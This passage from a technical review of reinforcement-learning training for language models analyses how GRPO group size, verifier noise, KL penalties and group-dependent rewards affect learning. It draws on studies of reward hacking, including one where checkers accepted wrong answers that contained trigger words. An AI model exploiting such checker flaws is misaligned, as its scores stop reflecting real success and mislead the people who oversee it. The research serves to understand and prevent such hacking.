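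The coefficients for the main test came from ten runs of the smaller model with groups of 16. Deng and colleagues then simulated eight training recipes for the larger model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. Six recipes used groups of 16, one used groups of 32 and one used groups of 64.

| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
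|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack predicted the median onset more accurately than using five real runs to predict the median of the other five. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and so had the same value by definition. Leaving that recipe out raises the average error to 12.9 per cent for SimHack and 26.9 per cent for the real runs. SimHack's error was 19.3 per cent for groups of 32, its largest error on any of the eight recipes, and 8.5 per cent for groups of 64. The rules it learned from groups of 16 therefore worked fairly well for larger groups.

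In the real runs, more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to larger groups being more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

However, every run in this comparison used 16 prompts per step and the same learning rate, so groups of 16, 32 and 64 meant 256, 512 and 1,024 rollouts per step. Larger groups made discovery more likely and gave a lone hack more weight, but they also made the whole update less noisy. Less noise could speed up hacking on its own, because Adam divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, including their noise. With less noise, the weights move further in the average direction at each step, whether that leads to honest solutions or to hacks.

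Onset is also measured in steps. If a run with groups of 64 reaches onset in half as many steps as a run with groups of 16, it has still generated twice as many rollouts. It would have to reach onset in less than a quarter as many steps to start hacking after fewer rollouts. Variation between seeds makes such comparisons harder. When the ten runs with groups of 32 were split into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by an average of 40 per cent.

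Two more sets of runs would separate these causes. One would use 64 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, matching the 1,024 rollouts per step in the runs with the largest groups. The other would use four prompts per step with 64 rollouts each, matching the 256 rollouts per step in the runs with the smallest groups. SimHack could simulate both with very little compute, but its coefficients come from runs with 16 prompts per step and might not carry over.

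The order of the prompts also had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orders, and in real runs hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average with these than with four standard orders. Accuracy before hacking began, counting only honest solutions, was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy prompts than it did with many of the other orders. This may be because the hard prompts are then grouped late in training, when few honest solutions compete with hacks for reward.

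### Rare behaviour at equal numbers of rollouts

One study compares group sizes at the same number of rollouts, though the rare behaviour in it is legitimate. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. Sometimes the usual tool for removing an obstacle never works, and the model has to switch to another tool that it seldom tries. Training depends only on the reward, so the chance of discovering this behaviour is calculated the same way as for a hack.

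Each run used mean-centred advantages and 200 steps of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts. The model learned to switch in nine out of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16, three out of ten with groups of 64, and one out of ten with groups of 256. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, calculated before training. One run in ten learned the behaviour when the expected number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

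This probably happened because switching could succeed on only a minority of the puzzles. Over the whole run, groups of 256 covered 400 puzzles, compared with 25,600 for groups of 4, so the successes came in a few large clusters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second success in the same group adds little to the first. The average push towards switching cannot explain the result, because mean-centred advantages make it almost the same at every group size.

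As with rare hidden words, a low starting rate delayed learning but did not prevent it. When the switch was so rare that no run learned it with the standard budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation did not help the rare behaviour in these models. Runs with the division needed about one and a half times as many successful groups, the opposite of what the √(G − 1) advantage alone would suggest. This may be because the division also amplifies rare failures on easy puzzles, which compete with the rare successes. The result is most relevant to hacks that only a few prompts allow, since a loophole open on every prompt would not produce such clusters.

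## Whether group size changes the final policy or only the speed

In some of the SimHack runs, more rollouts per prompt made hacking start at an earlier step. That is a difference in speed, and a run with smaller groups might reach the same policy later.

With a single prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, the expected update is w(p)∇p, where p is the pass rate and group size affects only the weight w(p). Group size therefore changes only how fast the pass rate rises, as long as the steps are small enough for sampling noise to average out.

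GRPO's shift towards the arcsine objective can make runs with different group sizes follow different paths when prompts share parameters. The paths can also diverge if the objective has a second term, rollouts affect one another's rewards, or the noise does not average out.

### A verifier that makes random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether a noisy verifier slows training or changes its outcome. In their model, the verifier passes a correct answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong answer with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). If c is the probability that a rollout is correct, the pass rate is

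$$p = \text{FPR} + Y c, \qquad Y = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Statisticians call Y *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

As long as the two error rates stay constant, ∇p = Y∇c, and the expected update is w(p)Y∇c. The model gets better at the task if Y is positive and worse if Y is negative. In the one-weight model used earlier, this becomes

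$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,w(p)\,Y\,[c(1-c)]^2,$$

where η is the learning rate.

Rad and colleagues use the large-group weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)). In their account, a finite group of size G only adds noise proportional to 1/√G, which they compare to genetic drift in a small population. At ordinary group sizes, the average speed also changes because the weight w(p) is below its large-group limit.

The speed also depends on the type of error the verifier makes. For example, two verifiers can both have Y = 0.3, with a strict one that rejects 70 per cent of correct answers and every wrong one, and a lenient one that accepts every correct answer and 70 per cent of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the pass rate is 0.04 with the strict verifier and 0.74 with the lenient one. By the formula, GRPO learns 2.3 times as fast from the strict verifier as from the lenient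 one when groups are very large, but only 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight. The direction of learning is the same for both verifiers at both group sizes.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the test results. Before training, Qwen solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

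| Youden's index | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of the index predicted the direction of learning each time. It is less clear whether noise affects only the speed. Accuracy with noise was still below the noise-free result after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where longer runs would end. Every run used groups of eight, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about group size.

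At an index of 0.3, the strict verifier slightly outperformed the lenient one, in line with the calculation above. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formula for late training, but the formula predicts the opposite, that errors vanish faster when the verifier accepts every correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that random errors mostly slow learning, with some exceptions. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, even though the index was still positive, at 0.4, so the sign rule leaves out something about the model being trained.

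### Mistakes the model can learn to exploit

Random checker errors give the model no pattern to learn. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword, that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger. Accuracy was 85.6 per cent with a sound checker, 64.3 per cent when the trigger was the opening "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage because the advantage it gave was too small.

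Youden's index fails to predict these collapses. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and one kind of wrong answer (the hack), TPR is 1 and the index can never be negative, so the random-error model predicts improvement throughout. But FPR rises as the model learns the hack. The gradient of the pass rate is ∇c + ∇h, where h is the probability of the hack, so part of every update goes towards the hack.

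Which accepted answer benefits most depends on how common each one already is. For a policy with a separate parameter for every answer, the logarithm of h/c changes at a rate proportional to

$$w(p)\,(1-p)\,(h-c).$$

If the hack starts at 20 per cent and the correct answer at 10, the hack's lead grows. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern among correct solutions, where the most likely one at the start eventually dominates. Since group size enters only through w(p), the hack has the same lead along the way for every group size. If h and c are nearly tied, though, sampling noise in small groups could determine which one gets ahead.

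A growing share of hacks does not always lower accuracy, because the pass rate may be rising too. If q is the share of passing answers that are hacks, accuracy is p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues show that accuracy falls at any moment when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

Early in training, p may rise fast enough to hide the shift. Once p has levelled off, even slow growth in q reduces accuracy.

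### Hacks that work on many prompts

When prompts share parameters, how a hack on one prompt develops also depends on the other prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from 1 to 64, while keeping the number of errors per problem fixed.

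Before training, the chance that an accepted answer was wrong, averaged over problems, was 0.128. After training, it fell to 0.025 when each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer, and rose to 0.160 when all 64 shared one. True accuracy after training was 97.4 per cent with separate wrong answers and 84.0 per cent with a shared one. In a control with separate parameters for each problem, the amount of hacking barely depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer.

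The explanation is that updates from different prompts push the model in opposite directions. When the model gives the wrong answer on a problem that accepts it, the update makes that answer more likely on similar problems too. When a problem rejects the answer, it scores below the baseline and the update makes it less likely everywhere. If only one problem accepts the hack, updates from the other 63 counteract it.

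The increase from 0.128 to 0.160 is unreliable because it comes largely from one of ten runs, which ended at 0.56. The median was 0.11, below the starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, hacking on the fully shared answer rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60. Hacking was more common for widely shared answers at every learning rate where training converged, but whether it ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate.

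These main runs used exact gradients and mean-centred advantages, which corresponds to an infinite group. GRPO would reweight the prompts, changing the balance between those that push a hack up and those that push it down. If gradients for the same wrong answer point in similar directions on all prompts, a prompt that accepts the hack pushes it up in proportion to w(p)(1 − p), and a prompt that rejects the hack pushes it down in proportion to w(p)p, each multiplied by the probability of giving that answer on that prompt. A hard prompt with p = 0.05 can therefore push a hack up 19 times as strongly as it can push one down. GRPO gives this prompt 1.3 times the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5 in groups of eight, and 2.2 times in groups of sixty-four. Larger groups should therefore favour hacks that hard prompts accept, which could change the final policy as well as the speed of training, but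 this prediction hasn't been tested.

### The resting point under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, training on a single solvable prompt ends at a pass rate of 1 for every group size. With the penalty, training stops where the gradients of the reward and the penalty balance. Group size changes only the reward's gradient, so it changes where training stops.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse these resting points, which they call stationary policies. Setting the gradient of GRPO's objective to zero gives, for each answer y,

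$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and A(y) is the expected advantage of y when the other rollouts come from π. Consider a question with one right and one wrong answer, and a reference model that is right with probability p₀. The expected advantage of the right answer is (1 − p)w(p), so the final pass rate satisfies

$$p - p_0 = \frac{p(1-p)\,w(p)}{\beta}.$$

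For groups of two, w(p) = 1 and this is a quadratic equation with the solution

$$p = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta p_0}}{2}.$$

With β = 1 and p₀ = 0.25, the final pass rate is exactly 0.5. The table gives solutions for other group sizes with the same reference model.

| Penalty strength | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 8 | G = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.04 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
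| β = 1 | 50.0% | 59.2% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 70.6% |

A larger group acts like a weaker KL penalty. The factor of √2 between groups of two and three does not affect the final policy when the reward is the only term, but it does when there is a penalty. At β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, the effect on accuracy is small, though the error rate falls from 3.0 per cent with groups of two to 0.4 per cent with groups of sixty-four. Leave-one-out advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation have w(p) = 1 for every p, so the final policy no longer depends on group size. Many recent recipes have no KL penalty and so avoid the problem.

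A KL penalty also makes verifier noise affect the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at an intermediate accuracy, which is closer to the reference model's when the verifier is less informative. With the penalty, both noise and group size therefore affect the final policy as well as the speed.

Groups of two can also change the final policy because their normalised advantages depend only on which answer has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this makes the reward term the same as the preference term in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on pairwise comparisons between answers. In very large groups, the reward term becomes the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

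When rewards are noisy, the answer that wins most comparisons may not have the highest average reward. Suppose a judge always gives answer A 0.5 points, and gives answer B 2 points 40 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 0.8, but A wins 60 per cent of comparisons with B. If the model starts with an even mixture of the two and there is no KL penalty, training with groups of two leads it to give A, while training with very large groups favours B. With fixed pass-or-fail rewards, the answer that wins the comparison always has the higher average.

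### Rewards that depend on the other rollouts

Some recipes reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, or for ranking above them. These rewards break an assumption in the proof that a group baseline adds no bias, which is that one answer doesn't affect another's reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out the consequences.

Take a diversity bonus equal to a rollout's average distance from the rest of its group. An unusual answer earns a bonus for itself, and it also raises the bonuses of the others by the same total amount, so its full contribution to the group is twice its own bonus. A leave-one-out baseline adds nothing for the help to the others. It subtracts their average reward, which the unusual answer has just raised. The fraction of the correct credit that remains is

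$$\frac{1-\frac{1}{G-1}}{2} = \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

This is zero for groups of two, because each rollout is equally far from the other and the bonus cancels. It stays below one half at any group size.

Unlike an ordinary reward, a ranking reward that gives each rollout the fraction of the others it beats has the same average in every group, because one rollout's gain is another's loss. Training still pushes the model towards winning, and subtracting the average of the other rollouts' rewards strengthens that push by a factor of G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. When a recipe adds this ranking reward to an ordinary one, increasing the group size from two to eight therefore cuts the ranking's relative weight by 43 per cent.

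The paper tested the theory by training a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions with the same spread of opinions as people in a given country. The reward for an answer was twice its share in the survey minus the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. The average of this reward is highest when the model reproduces the survey exactly. Under GRPO it settles elsewhere. For a question on which people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the formulas give these end points:

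| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| G = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| G = 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| G = 8 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Very large groups | 67% | 27% | 7% |

The next table lists the theoretical weights alongside the measured errors on new questions. All runs used 256 rollouts per step for 200 steps, so extra sampling does not explain the differences. The error is the squared distance from the survey's distribution, and the untrained model's error was 0.197. Team-GRPO, the corrected method, credits each rollout with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward.

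| | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a diversity bonus that GRPO keeps | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Weight of a ranking reward | 2 | 4/3 | 8/7 |
| Survey error, GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Survey error, Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model far worse than before training. On 97 per cent of the test items, at least nine in ten of the model's answers were the same. GRPO's error barely fell when the group size rose from four to eight, although the theory predicts some improvement. Team-GRPO's objective is the same at every group size and, as expected, its error hardly changed.

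For a simple distance bonus, an engineer can restore the right balance by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two. For a reward that multiplies quality by diversity, in general no coefficient restores the right gradient at any group size. On open-ended writing prompts, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. Training on this kind of reward with GRPO reduced the number to 2.65 with groups of two and 3.51 with groups of eight, while Team-GRPO raised it to about 4.55 in both cases.

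### Training on random rewards

When rewards are assigned by coin flip, there is no objective for group size to change, so any difference between group sizes must come from noise or from the rest of the training procedure. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used coin-flip rewards to train three checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. They ran each setting with five seeds, for 500 updates per run.

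| Checkpoint | Gained over 10 points, G = 4 | Gained over 10 points, G = 8 | Average change, G = 4 | Average change, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +7.5 | +0.8 |
| Early in the next stage | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +8.9 | −4.0 |
| Late in the next stage | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +13.8 | −6.1 |

In the most extreme run, with groups of four, accuracy rose from 16.0 to 85.5 per cent. In another run from the same checkpoint, it fell from 21.0 to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy rose or fell by more than ten percentage points in eight of the fifteen runs with groups of four and in four of the fifteen with groups of eight.

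Finite-sample drift could produce this pattern. The rewards are independent of the answers, so the average gradient is zero, but each individual gradient still moves the weights in some direction. Mao and colleagues show that the variance of one prompt's gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G},$$

where the numerator is the chance that the group does not tie. This is 0.219 for groups of four and 0.124 for groups of eight. Under plain gradient ascent, the weights would wander about 1.33 times as far with groups of four over the same number of steps.

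Wandering can raise average accuracy even though its direction is random. In the one-weight model, if accuracy starts at 16 per cent, moving the weight by 2 changes it to 58 or 2.5 per cent, depending on the direction, for an average of 30. A move of 1.5 gives 46 or 4 per cent, an average of 25. Longer random moves help on average here because accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. From a starting accuracy of 84 per cent, the same moves would lower accuracy on average.

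The optimiser weakens this explanation. Mao and colleagues trained with AdamW, which cancels most of the difference in gradient size, so the weights should drift about equally far with either group size. In their earlier, broader sweep of 1,224 runs over many settings, the rate of gains was 11.4 per cent with groups of four and 10.9 per cent with groups of eight, which fits that expectation.

Five seeds are too few to settle whether group size changes the final policy. The three checkpoints used the same seeds, so Mao and colleagues average over checkpoints and compare five pairs instead of fifteen. Their test on the average change gives a p-value of 0.31. Even if all five pairs had favoured groups of four, the two-sided p-value could not have been lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. Seeing no large gains in five runs is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with large gains in as many as 52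 per cent of runs. A better test would use dozens of seeds and compare AdamW with plain gradient descent, because plain gradient descent preserves the difference in step size that the drift explanation depends on.
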